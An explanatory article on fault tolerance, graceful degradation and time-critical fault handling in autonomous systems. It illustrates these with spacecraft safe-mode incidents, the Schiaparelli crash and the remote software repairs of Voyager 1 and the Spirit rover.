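# Fault tolerance and graceful degradation in autonomous systems under attack and time pressure

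## Faults, failures and the time available to respond

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep delivering its required function when something in it has gone wrong. In graceful degradation, a system that can no longer do everything gives up its less important functions in a planned order so that the essential ones survive. Both matter especially in autonomous systems, such as space probes, self-driving cars and drones, which choose and carry out actions with little human supervision. If the cruise control fails in an ordinary car, the driver can brake. An autonomous machine has to carry its own backup on board or survive until help arrives.

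An autonomous system's options for handling a fault depend on how long it has before harm follows and whether someone is trying to make matters worse. A probe coasting towards Jupiter can shut most of itself down and wait for engineers on Earth, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway or a drone whose enemy is jamming its radio cannot.

### Fault, error, failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that are interchangeable in everyday speech, because each marks a different point at which someone can step in. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, take their definitions from dependable computing. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that could lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service.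 For example, a cracked solder joint in a car's wheel sensor is a fault. The speed of zero that the car's computer then stores is an error. The failure occurs when the car, moving at full speed, acts on that value.

A fault does not always lead to an error, nor an error to a failure. A fault can lie dormant, like a bug in landing software during the years of cruise before the landing, and an error can sit unnoticed in memory until a function reads it. Fault tolerance aims to intervene before the fault or error leads to a failure.

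Lussier and colleagues also sort faults by origin. Physical faults come from nature (radiation, wear), design faults come from the people who built the system, and interaction faults come from other systems and users, including both operator mistakes and deliberate attacks. Which remedy can work depends on the fault's origin. A second, identical computer helps when a chip in the first one burns out, but it doesn't help with a software bug, because both computers run the same software.

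What counts as a fault also depends on which level of the system is being analysed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) treats the failure of a component as a fault of the larger system that contains it. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) illustrates the same point with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Investigators traced the break-up to an overheated wing, the overheating to a hole in the wing's leading edge, and the hole to foam that fell off the external tank during ascent. For the tank's designers, the loss of foam was a failure with its own cause to be found.

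### What survives the fault

ISO 26262 defines fault tolerance as the ability to deliver a specified functionality in the presence of one or more specified faults. A system that meets this definition may still fail under other faults. NASA warns that claiming fault tolerance without naming the faults is potentially dangerous, because it leads designers and managers to believe that the system can withstand all faults.

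Graceful degradation similarly requires stating in advance what must survive, because otherwise almost any breakdown can be called graceful. Bychkov (2026), in *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems*, proposes measuring it separately for each function, using a quality that varies over time, Q(t), and a minimum acceptable quality, Qmin. His strict definition requires that no disturbance on an agreed list ever push Q(t) below Qmin. The weaker definition lets Q(t) fall below Qmin if it recovers to at least Qmin within a finite time and stays at or above it. Because this allows a function to stop completely for a while, Bychkov also measures the depth of the dip. A data logger can stop for a minute with little harm, but losing steering for one second may kill someone. His case studies are analytical, so the scheme is best read as a way to specify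 requirements. It is not yet known how well it predicts the behaviour of real machines.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) defines a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Whether a state is safe depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. When an automated car pulls over after a fault, the stop it reaches is called its minimal risk condition. This condition is not necessarily safe, because the car relies on other road users to adapt to it.

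Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because the car industry used the terms "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" often but inconsistently. They separate outcomes by four criteria: whether a fault is present, whether the system can hold a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether it does so with at least its nominal performance, the performance expected of a fault-free system.

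| Regime after a fault | Safe state | Function | Performance | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | held | continues | nominal or better | electronic steering with two motors, where the surviving motor can supply all the torque required |
| Fail-degraded | held | continues | below nominal | an engine's limp-home mode, which lets the trip go on at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | held | ceases | none | stability control that shuts down and lights a warning for the driver |
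| Fail-unsafe | lost | may or may not continue | irrelevant | steering that stops working at speed with nothing to replace it |

In the steering example, a motor and the steering system as a whole can have different labels. Suppose one of the two motors develops a fault and a protective mechanism stops it from applying torque. That motor is fail-safe because it stops working without resisting the other motor. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can provide the full required torque, and fail-degraded if it can provide less than that but still enough to steer safely. If it cannot provide even that much, the steering is unsafe even though the faulty motor was fail-safe.

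Each label also applies only to a particular combination of faults. A system with 20 possible faults has more than a million combinations of them, and a single combination that the designers failed to cover invalidates a label attached to the whole system. Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least", and that nobody had yet tried their definitions in series production. Usage still varies. Some authors call a system fail-operational if it keeps a core function running just long enough to reach a stop, and NASA uses "fail-safe" for a system that preserves a critical subset of its functions. A manufacturer's claim that a car is fail-operational therefore means little unless it specifies which faults are covered and what the car can still do after they occur.

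### The fault-handling loop

Each of these outcomes depends on a mechanism that notices the problem and acts. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues treat that mechanism as a control loop laid over the ordinary ones. An ordinary loop, such as a thermostat's, measures a quantity and acts to bring it back to a target. The fault-handling loop checks whether the ordinary loops are still working and, if they are not, tries to put the machine into a state they can control again. Its four steps are detect, diagnose, decide and respond.

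Detection starts with a threshold that separates acceptable readings from unacceptable ones. The next step is usually a filter, commonly a "three-strike" counter, which ignores a bad reading unless it persists, because a single bad reading may come from noise or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

Diagnosis means locating the cause and, where possible, identifying its nature. Very different causes can trip the same detector. If a satellite turns too slowly, the cause may be a stuck thruster valve, debris in a propellant line, or a loss of power to the valve. Johnson and colleagues point out that if three components are equally suspect and the system has time to try only one, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. If it has time to try all three, it will find the faulty one without knowing more in advance, provided the search itself works.

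Designers often decide on the response years earlier and build it into the software, so that a given detection triggers it at once. Decisions on the ground can be more open, and can also turn out wrong.

The response may hide the fault's effects from the rest of the system, restore the lost function, or change the goal. NASA's example of a changed goal is an aborted crewed launch, in which the vehicle stops trying to reach orbit and brings the crew home. Another example is a spacecraft's safe mode, in which it stops its science work and secures power and radio contact. Safe mode often begins before anyone knows the fault's cause. Many responses require knowing only which component to take out of service, and skipping a more detailed diagnosis saves time.

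### The race against the clock

While the loop runs, the fault's effects spread. NASA defines the time to criticality as the time they take to reach the point where they irrevocably compromise an objective. The loop is useful only if it finishes first:

*time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to respond < time to criticality*

Suppose a machine needs 100 ms to detect a fault, 50 ms to diagnose it and decide what to do, and 200 ms to act. The total is 350 ms, which leaves 150 ms to spare if the limit is 500 ms. But if the 100 ms covers only one sensor reading, and an engineer reduces false alarms by requiring three bad readings before the machine declares a fault, detection takes 300 ms and the total rises to 550 ms. The machine then misses the limit every time, even though each part works as designed.

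The delays that upset this calculation often have ordinary causes, such as a slow sensor, a queue on a data link or a computer's processing cycle. A missing signal is a particular problem because software waiting for it may wait forever. In an automatic emergency braking example, *Maxwait* (2026) uses a timer to trigger the software that combines lidar and radar data, so that the software detects a missing input within a bounded time. The remotely driven wheelchair in *AVD* (2026) also uses a timer, called a watchdog, which raises the alarm unless the system keeps resetting it. When valid control signals stop arriving, the watchdog expires after 500 ms and commands zero speed, and the brake engages after another 1,000 ms without a signal. This delay of 1.5 seconds is acceptable at wheelchair speed, but a car at motorway speed would travel about 45 metres in that time.

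The deadline for responding to a fault is easy to misjudge because it can come long before the visible failure. A probe that leaks propellant during cruise may fly normally for years, but its deadline is the moment when too little propellant remains for the work at its destination. NASA warns that a large leak may not be the worst case, because it is easier to detect, and a slow leak may drain more propellant before a monitor detects it.

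The available time also limits the choice of remedy. Software can recover from an error by rollback, which means restarting from a saved earlier state. Lussier and colleagues call this the most popular form of recovery for physical faults, but consider it poorly suited to hard real-time deadlines. Running the same computation on three or more units and taking the majority result avoids the delay but requires extra hardware.

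Car engineers use a close equivalent of time to criticality, the fault tolerant time interval. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) report that ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. The standard calls for engineers to identify this interval and divide it up, but according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), it gives very little guidance on how. A test engineer who injects a fault knows when the interval began, but the onset of the hazardous event is harder to determine. Jones and colleagues found that common practice left this to subjective judgement. They propose instead a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors, with a fixed threshold.

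For some functions, a natural marker shows when the time to respond has run out. *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020), from the steering manufacturer JTEKT, treats lane departure as the event to prevent, whether the automatic steering stops or steers more than it should. Even then, the interval depends on the situation. A software fault that makes a driver-assistance system accelerate is harmless on an empty road, but *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) classes the same command as unsafe when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and the gap is shorter than a set time, for example 2.5 seconds. The standard uses the shortest interval across all such situations. This is prudent, but it can mean designers have to meet a limit that applies only in rare moments.

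### The odds of success, and the price of false alarms

Speed is necessary but not sufficient, since every step of the loop can also go wrong. Johnson and colleagues estimate the loop's chance of success as a product of conditional probabilities. Some detector must be capable of seeing this kind of fault at all, which they call coverage. Given coverage, the detector must actually fire; given detection, the diagnosis must be right; given the diagnosis, so must the decision; and given all of that, the response must work in time. With values of 0.95, 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.97 for the five stages, the result is

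0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.85.

Each stage is at least 95 per cent effective, but about 15 faults in 100 still get through. Perfecting coverage would raise the share of faults stopped from about 85 to about 89 per cent, while a perfect decision stage would barely change it.

The product is also zero if any one factor is zero, and time pressure can make one zero. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical planetary probe whose computer stops, and a watchdog timer that detects this and reboots it. During cruise, they assume the reboot is 95 per cent effective. With coverage of 99 per cent and detection of 99.9 per cent, the loop then has about a 94 per cent chance of saving the mission. During orbit insertion, the engine burn that lets a planet's gravity capture the probe, they put the reboot's effectiveness at 0 per cent because it takes longer than the probe can go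 without control. The probe therefore misses its orbit however well the other stages perform. These figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method, but the drop to zero follows from the timing alone. Normally the designers forbid responses to run in parallel because they might interfere with one another. During orbit insertion they accept that risk because there is no time to try one response after another.

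The product does not account for false alarms, which can make the machine respond to a fault that does not exist by switching off a healthy component, abandoning an observation or stopping in traffic. Johnson and colleagues count these as failure scenarios that would not exist without the fault-handling loop, and subtract the harm they cause from the loop's benefit.

The harm from needless responses can outweigh the benefit of preventing accidents. If a real fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, a false alarm occurs once in 1,000 hours, and a loop stops 85 per cent of real faults from becoming accidents, then over 10,000 hours the loop prevents, on average, 0.85 of an accident and produces ten needless responses. It does more harm than good if one needless response does more than 8.5 per cent as much harm as an accident. A needless response may mean a few lost days for a cruising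 probe, but it may leave a car standing still in a fast lane.

A tighter threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. A filter can reduce false alarms without loosening the threshold, but it takes longer because it needs more readings. A machine that doesn't have that time must act on less evidence.

### Slack

This spare time, together with the freedom to use it, is called slack. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies it to autonomous machines. When a system has slack, people have time to use their judgement, bend a rule or change what the system is doing. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next, with little time or room to intervene. According to Perrow, tight coupling is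 most dangerous when the system is also complex, so that its parts interact in ways its designers did not foresee.

His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. The emergency pumps started, but a valve that should have let their water through was closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have revealed it. The reactor shut itself down as intended. Then a pressure-relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

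The loop had plenty of detection, with some 2,000 alarms in the control room, and the automatic responses were quick, but diagnosis failed. Shutting down was also not enough to reach a safe state, because the core kept producing heat and still needed water.

Scharre follows Perrow in concluding that such accidents are unlikely on any given day but inevitable over a long enough period. His cases support this conclusion less firmly than the point about time. Most are accidents, chosen because things went wrong, so they show how events unfold when there is no slack but not how often this happens. Scharre accepts that designers often cannot predict the rate. His practical measure of the damage an autonomous system can do does not depend on accidents being inevitable. The damage grows with the hazard of the system's task and with the time between the start of a failure and a person's corrective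 action.

Slack varies enormously between machines. A very distant probe may have to wait two days for a signal to travel to Earth and back. If it can keep itself warm, powered and pointed at Earth, it can tolerate that wait, and its engineers can take weeks more to work out a repair. A car at 108 km/h travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second, and more than 10 metres in the 350 ms of the loop worked out above. The probe's wait for a reply is about 350,000 times as long as the car's whole 500 ms limit.

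The time available to respond depends on the fault and when it occurs, so spacecraft can't simply be classed as slow and cars as fast. The rebooting probe had ample time to respond during cruise but none during orbit insertion. Johnson and colleagues note that electrical failures generally bring a system down within milliseconds, while failures of thermal protection may take hours, days or weeks.

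The settings in which machines have to recover are therefore better sorted by conditions than by type of machine. In a predictable and slow setting, such as a probe's cruise, the hazards are mostly known and help can arrive before the deadline. In a time-critical setting, such as motorway driving or a planetary landing, the machine has to finish the whole loop by itself, in seconds or less. In an adversarial setting, such as a battlefield or a network under attack, an opponent chooses the faults. Scharre stresses that accidents there can begin with hacking or false data as well as with a broken part. A success rate of 85 per cent describes faults that arrive by chance, so it is unreliable against an opponent who knows the system and will look for the faults it cannot handle.

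## Safe mode: stopping and waiting for help

A probe cruising between planets can respond to many faults by entering safe mode, a step engineers call safing. While idle, the probe keeps coasting along its path and does not obstruct other craft. But it must be able to survive the wait, and help must arrive before the next event that cannot be postponed.

### From the trigger to the wait

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the routine that most probes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) follow. A monitoring program requests a response when a reading, such as a voltage or a temperature, stays past its threshold for a set number of samples. This delay reduces false alarms, and it can also give newly switched-on hardware time to settle or let a more specialised monitor act first.

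JPL automates a response only when engineers on the ground could not realistically act in time. Morgan gives an example from Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017. If a valve failed to close after Cassini pressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth more than an hour later, so the probe had to handle that fault itself. For most other faults, safe mode keeps a spacecraft in a known condition until engineers can work out what happened.

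The standard safe-mode routine switches off nonessential equipment and turns the spacecraft so that no part gets too hot or too cold. It also switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries less data than the main dish but doesn't need to be pointed as accurately. It then cancels the command sequence in progress, because the spacecraft should not continue a planned manoeuvre with so much of its equipment off.

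A severe power shortage needs its own response, because safe mode is a program and cannot run if the main computer loses power. Cassini drew electricity from three generators heated by decaying plutonium. If one shorted out, the power system would isolate all three, shed the nonessential loads, restore a steady voltage and restart the essential hardware, including the computer. It would also set flags to record the event, which the computer would read before reconnecting the two healthy generators and running the safe-mode routine.

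Cassini also had to handle periods without commands, which could mean that its receiver had broken or that engineers had nothing to send. It ran a countdown timer, usually set to several days, that restarted whenever a command arrived. If the timer reached zero, the software treated this as a fault, ran the safe-mode routine and paused for 15 hours so that engineers could try to make contact. If they could not, the software began swapping radio units, with pauses of five to seven hours between changes, and eventually switched to the backup computer. Most JPL fault responses switch themselves off after their last step so that a false alarm cannot keep them running indefinitely, but this one repeats until a command gets through.

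### What must hold during the wait

Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes safe mode as power-positive, thermally stable and communicative. The spacecraft must generate at least as much electricity as it uses, stay within its temperature limits, and be able to receive commands and report its condition. These requirements depend on one another. If the propellant freezes, the spacecraft can no longer use its thrusters, and its antenna eventually drifts away from Earth. Engineers may then know what is wrong but be unable to send the commands to fix it.

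The system must also keep meeting these requirements until it has recovered. Cassini had to stay safe without help for two weeks, and its engineers were supposed to have it working again by then.

JPL keeps the automatic responses predictable by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. If a second alarm goes off while a response is running, the software treats it as a symptom of the first fault. JPL also usually does not require these responses to protect against design errors, operator errors or sabotage.

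### How often probes stop, and for how long

In *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari, Imken and Lightsey analyse a JPL database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, from Galileo, launched in 1989, to missions still flying when they wrote. Imken and other engineers compiled the database from records at several NASA centres and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. For each event, they recorded when it happened, the mission phase, the course of the recovery and the root cause, which they classed as environment, hardware, software, operations or unknown.

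Pujari and colleagues fitted Weibull distributions, a standard tool for failure times, to the gaps between events and to the recovery times. The distribution gives the probability that something has happened by time *t* as

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β].

The scale θ sets the typical length of time. As time passes without the event, its chance of occurring in the next moment falls if the shape β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1.

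| | Shape β | Scale θ | Mean | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the next safe-mode event | 0.867 | 227.9 days | 245 days | 80% within 400 days |
| Recovery time | 1.144 | 59.0 hours | 56 hours | 71.5% within 72 hours |

The two means imply that a probe is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. With a shape parameter of 0.867, the chance of another safing falls from about 0.58 per cent a day on the tenth day after an event to about 0.37 per cent on the 300th. Pooling 21 craft with different but constant rates would produce the same pattern, so the fall does not establish that individual probes become more stable after a fault. The rates do differ between missions, with one Mars mission in the database averaging 186 days between events and a mission with electric propulsion averaging 276.

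A mixture of two Weibull distributions fits the recovery times better than a single one. In the mixture, about 5 per cent of recoveries cluster around nine days, and the rest take two days on average. The overall average is nearly the same in both models, but the chance that a recovery takes more than a week rises from 3.7 per cent with the single distribution to about 6 per cent with the mixture. In both models, fewer than one recovery in a thousand would take longer than Cassini's two weeks.

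The signal's travel time is only part of an outage. Engineers may not learn of the event until the next scheduled radio contact. They then have to investigate, agree on a correction, send it, and return the craft to normal operations. When Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed Mars orbiter, they assumed that contact occurred every three days and that restoring normal operations took 12 hours. More frequent contact would shorten outages without any change to the spacecraft, but it would require more antenna time and staff.

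The usable data set is smaller than the figure of 240 suggests. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, counts about 180 valid gaps between events and 120 valid recovery times, and notes that the recorded recovery times are usually too long. The analysis also ignores the quiet period between a mission's last event and its end, which makes the gaps look shorter than they are. A more serious limitation for judging safety is that the mean recovery time of 56 hours covers only safings from which the spacecraft recovered, since one that never recovers has no recovery time to record.

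### Voyager 1 runs out of things to switch off

Shedding loads works only if the craft is still running systems it can do without. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, had few such systems left by 2024. Its plutonium power source loses about 4 watts a year, and engineers had already turned off every nonessential system except the science instruments.

On 16 October 2024, engineers commanded Voyager 1 to turn on a heater. The probe should have had ample power for it, but the command triggered the fault protection software, which lowered the transmitter's data rate to save power. This also changed the signal that NASA's antennas had to look for. Signals took almost 23 hours each way, so the team learned of the problem only on 18 October, when the antennas could not find the probe's signal. Engineers found it later that day.

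On 19 October the signal disappeared completely. The team suspected that the fault protection had tripped twice more, turning off the main transmitter and switching to a much weaker one, which Voyager 1 had not used to contact Earth since 1981. According to NASA, the team was not certain that anyone could detect the weaker signal from that distance, but NASA's antennas picked it up. Engineers did not turn the main transmitter back on immediately because they did not yet know what had tripped the fault protection. They sent a command on 22 October to check the weaker transmitter, and re-established contact on 24 October.

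NASA later explained that in the past the software would have turned off less important equipment instead of the transmitter, but the only such equipment left was the instruments. The team turned the main transmitter back on in November and resumed collecting science data in the week of 18 November, about a month after the heater command.

The response protected the power supply but weakened the radio link that engineers needed for the recovery. If the backup signal had been too faint, they would have had to send commands without seeing the effects. They could wait two days for each exchange only because Voyager 1 had no upcoming manoeuvre or encounter.

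### Waiting with a deadline

The harm an outage does depends on when it happens. In November 2010, Cassini went into safe mode shortly before a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan. According to NASA JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*, it would probably not be fully working in time, but 53 more Titan flybys remained. Juno also has repeated opportunities as it orbits Jupiter. SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reports that it entered safe mode around its 71st close approach to the planet and then returned to normal operations.

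New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. It could not slow down or turn back, so it had only one chance at the flyby. Sending a command and receiving the reply took about nine hours. NASA planned to resume science operations on 7 July, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *safe mode in spacecraft*, and the craft was ready for the flyby. If the same fault had struck two days before the encounter, the team would have had only about a 55 per cent chance of being ready, based on the recovery times in JPL's database. That figure is rough, since a team under that deadline would work faster than usual.

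Spacecraft with electric propulsion face a less obvious deadline because their engines push weakly and have to run for weeks or months at a time. Safe mode switches the engines off, and *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) warns that the missed thrust can end a mission if too little time or fuel remains to make up for it. In the Mars orbiter simulation, total outage time over six years was 82 to 85 days at the 99.7th percentile.

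Trajectory designers therefore look for routes that can absorb an interruption. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) tests interruptions that start near the beginning, middle and end of a transfer. In its case study, about 90 per cent of the possible missed-thrust scenarios involved a single interruption. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) uses a simpler model in which the chance of failure or recovery does not depend on how long the craft has been working or waiting. The times to failure and recovery then follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 1, which is fairly close to the values fitted to JPL's data. But the model cannot reproduce the cluster of nine-day recoveries, which are the most likely to exhaust a mission's margin.

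### A safe orientation that was not safe

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after nine years in orbit, because its protective response put it in a dangerous position. NASA's review board traced the loss to an update that engineers had written to the wrong memory address five months earlier. The mistake removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction stored for emergencies.

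On 2 November a command drove a panel against its mechanical stop. In response, the fault protection turned the craft to an orientation in which the Sun overheated one of its two batteries. The power software treated the hot battery as overcharged and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and the craft lost power within about 12 hours. The emergency antenna direction was also wrong, so the craft could not send engineers its status.

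The spacecraft lost stable temperature, positive power and radio contact within half a day, although each automatic step was a reasonable response to the reading that triggered it. The original fault was an operator error, a kind of fault that JPL does not usually require automatic protection to cover. The error had also damaged the emergency settings, so the spacecraft was unfit for safe mode months before it needed it.

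### Events that cannot stop halfway

Some events, such as orbit insertion or a lander's descent, leave no time for safe mode. JPL programs such events as critical sequences. If a fault response interrupts an ordinary sequence, the software cancels the sequence and does not restart it by itself, but it resumes a critical sequence once the response is finished. According to Morgan, the response must let the event finish as and when required, and the safety of the spacecraft has lower priority until then. Engineers can also disable in advance any monitor or response that would do harm during the event.

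Aborting a maneuver can delay a mission or cause it to fail. In December 1998, software on the NEAR probe cut short the engine burn meant to bring it alongside the asteroid Eros, and engineers lost contact for 27 hours. NEAR was able to try again and entered orbit in February 2000, more than a year late, but a probe that misses a planet may not get a second attempt.

Restricting safe mode prevents a false alarm from ruining the event, but it also forces the craft to carry on with some real faults. The craft can then succeed only if the remaining software can still work out where the craft is and what to do next.

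### Schiaparelli, second by second

Schiaparelli was a lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016 to test its landing technology. The descent was meant to take about six minutes, and a radio signal took nearly ten to reach Earth, so nobody could intervene. ESA's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), reconstructs the events of 19 October from data the lander transmitted on the way down.

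| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | Accelerometers detect the atmosphere |
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute |
| about 14:45:24 | The lander rotates faster than its sensor can measure |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield drops away on a timer |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using radar data that had failed a consistency check |
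| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and back shell |
| 14:46:51 | The braking thrusters fire |
| 14:46:54 | The software cuts off the thrusters, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the surface at about 150 m/s (540 km/h) |

The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As it filled, the lander swung violently. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues found in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018) that the lander's rotation exceeded the sensor's limit of 187.5 degrees per second, saturating the sensor for about a second. The software calculated the lander's orientation as if it had rotated steadily at that limit for the whole second, which adds up to more than half a turn. The lander was actually swinging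 back and forth. It soon hung almost straight below its parachute, but the software's estimate of its orientation was now wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

The error did no damage for more than a minute, because a timer controlled the release of the heat shield. It mattered once the radar came on. The radar measured distance along its beams, and the software converted this into height using the estimated orientation:

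height = distance × cos(angle from vertical).

The cosine of an angle greater than 90 degrees is negative, so for a beam along the lander's axis, an error of 165 degrees would turn a true distance of 5 km into a height of about minus 4.8 km.

The software detected a problem when the radar and the inertial sensors disagreed for more than five seconds. Its designers had programmed it to use the radar anyway in that case, because the lander could not land without it. The radar was working correctly, but the estimated orientation was wrong. The software did not check that estimate, and it had no check to reject a height below ground level.

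That negative height met the condition for releasing the parachute. It also met the condition for stopping the thrusters, which depended on the lander's combined energy of motion and height. Per kilogram, this is

E = ½v² + gh,

where *v* is speed, *g* is Martian gravity (3.7 m/s²) and *h* is height. If *h* is minus 3,500 m, the second term is about minus 13,000 joules, which outweighs the first at any speed below about 160 m/s. The total was therefore far below the cut-off threshold as soon as the thrusters started. They fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander then activated its equipment for use on the ground, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) describes. It fell for another 34 seconds.

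The inquiry named four root causes, which West East Space reproduces. Engineers had underestimated the motion that the parachute would cause. The sensor's saturation signal lasted too long, and the software handled it badly. The approach to fault detection and robust design was insufficient. Managers had also controlled a subcontractor's hardware poorly. Nobody recorded the saturation signal's duration when accepting the sensor, and the project assumed it was 15 milliseconds. At 187.5 degrees per second, a signal that short would have added less than 3 degrees.

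The BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports that investigators thought a safe landing would still have been possible with other checks in place. A check for negative height could have exposed the error while the lander was still on its parachute, but the software would then have needed a correct orientation from another source. The lander carried only one inertial unit, and a second of the same type would probably have saturated at the same moment.

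## Repairing software from a distance

Safe mode keeps a spacecraft running but doesn't fix the fault. Engineers may be able to send a repair by radio if the fault is in the software, or if new software can work around broken hardware. Such a repair takes days or months, which is soon enough for a coasting probe but not for one that is landing. The Mars lander Schiaparelli, for example, hit the ground about two minutes after its software went wrong.

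### Voyager 1 and the dead memory chip

On 14 November 2023, eleven months before the heater command that left it without its main transmitter, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. The probe still received and carried out commands, but its steady radio signal contained only a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. The flight data subsystem, one of three onboard computers, normally packages the instruments' measurements with readings on the craft's health, and a separate unit prepares the packages for the transmitter. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* describes how the team ruled out other explanations and concluded that the flight data subsystem was at fault. They restarted it in December, but the data stayed unreadable.

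EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* reports that the engineers could not switch to the backup computer because its memory had failed in October 1981. To understand the remaining computer, they had to consult documents written decades earlier by people who had not anticipated this kind of problem.

On 1 March 2024 the team sent a command they called a "poke", which prompted the computer to try different sequences in its program in case one of them bypassed a corrupted section. The reply arrived on 3 March and differed from the earlier stream, though it was still not in the normal format. An engineer with NASA's network of deep-space antennas decoded it, and by 10 March the team knew it was a readout of the computer's entire memory. They compared it with a readout from before the fault and found that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt.

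That share fits the loss of a single chip. The memory holds 8,192 words of 16 bits each, and each chip stores one bit of 256 different words, so one dead chip corrupts 256 words, or 3.1 per cent of the memory. NASA could not determine whether the chip had been hit by a particle from space or had worn out after 46 years.

Some of the spoiled words held program code, which the engineers moved to memory that still worked. No free stretch was long enough to hold all of it, so they split the code into pieces, put the pieces in separate gaps and added instructions to jump from one to the next. They also had to correct every reference elsewhere in the program to the code's old location. On 18 April they sent the code that packages engineering data, so that they could see the probe's condition before changing anything else. On 20 April they received readable engineering data for the first time in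 five months. Commands sent on 17 May restored science data from two of the four working instruments, and the other two followed by June.

A JPL chief engineer quoted by EEJournal said that no development tools, test hardware or emulator for this computer still existed, so the Voyager team checked the new code only by reading it. This was risky because the team was changing memory addresses by hand, and NASA had lost Mars Global Surveyor after engineers wrote an update to the wrong address.

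A command took 22.5 hours to reach Voyager 1, and the reply took another 22.5. If engineers wait for each result before sending the next command, a 30-day month allows

30 × 24 ÷ 45 = 16 attempts.

Engineers can send commands without waiting for a reply, but then they don't know what the previous ones did. The signal's travel time accounts for only a small part of the outage. The 158 days between the first unreadable data and the first successful repair were long enough for 84 exchanges, and NASA's updates describe only a few. The memory readout took less than a day to reach Earth, and the team then needed a week to recognise it. The long delay mainly made the consequences of a wrong guess worse, which is a good reason to spend weeks on each command.

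### Spirit, the rover that kept restarting

Engineers had much less time to repair Spirit, a solar-powered NASA rover that landed on Mars in January 2004. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace its fault to how the software kept track of files. The rover stored its files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. At every start, the software built a map of these files in working memory. The map kept an entry for each deleted file, so deleting files did not shrink it.

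On 21 January, the Spirit rover's 18th Martian day, the map used up the last of its working memory. One wrong setting had let the map grow without limit. Another made the program that was trying to write a file stop instead of reporting an error and continuing. A monitor detected that the program had stopped and reset the computer, which rebuilt the map from the same flash memory and ran out of working memory again. Spirit rebooted more than 130 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

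The stopped program also blocked every other program's access to the files. Spirit could not send its recorded data or complete its evening shutdown, so its electronics ran all night and drained the batteries.

The engineers regained access because the designers had left them two ways in. When the software found during start-up that it needed another reset, it waited before resetting, for 15 minutes, then another 15, then an hour, so that commands from Earth could get through. On the 20th day, one radio session happened to fall within an hour-long wait, so it ran to its end and delivered the telemetry that revealed the resets.

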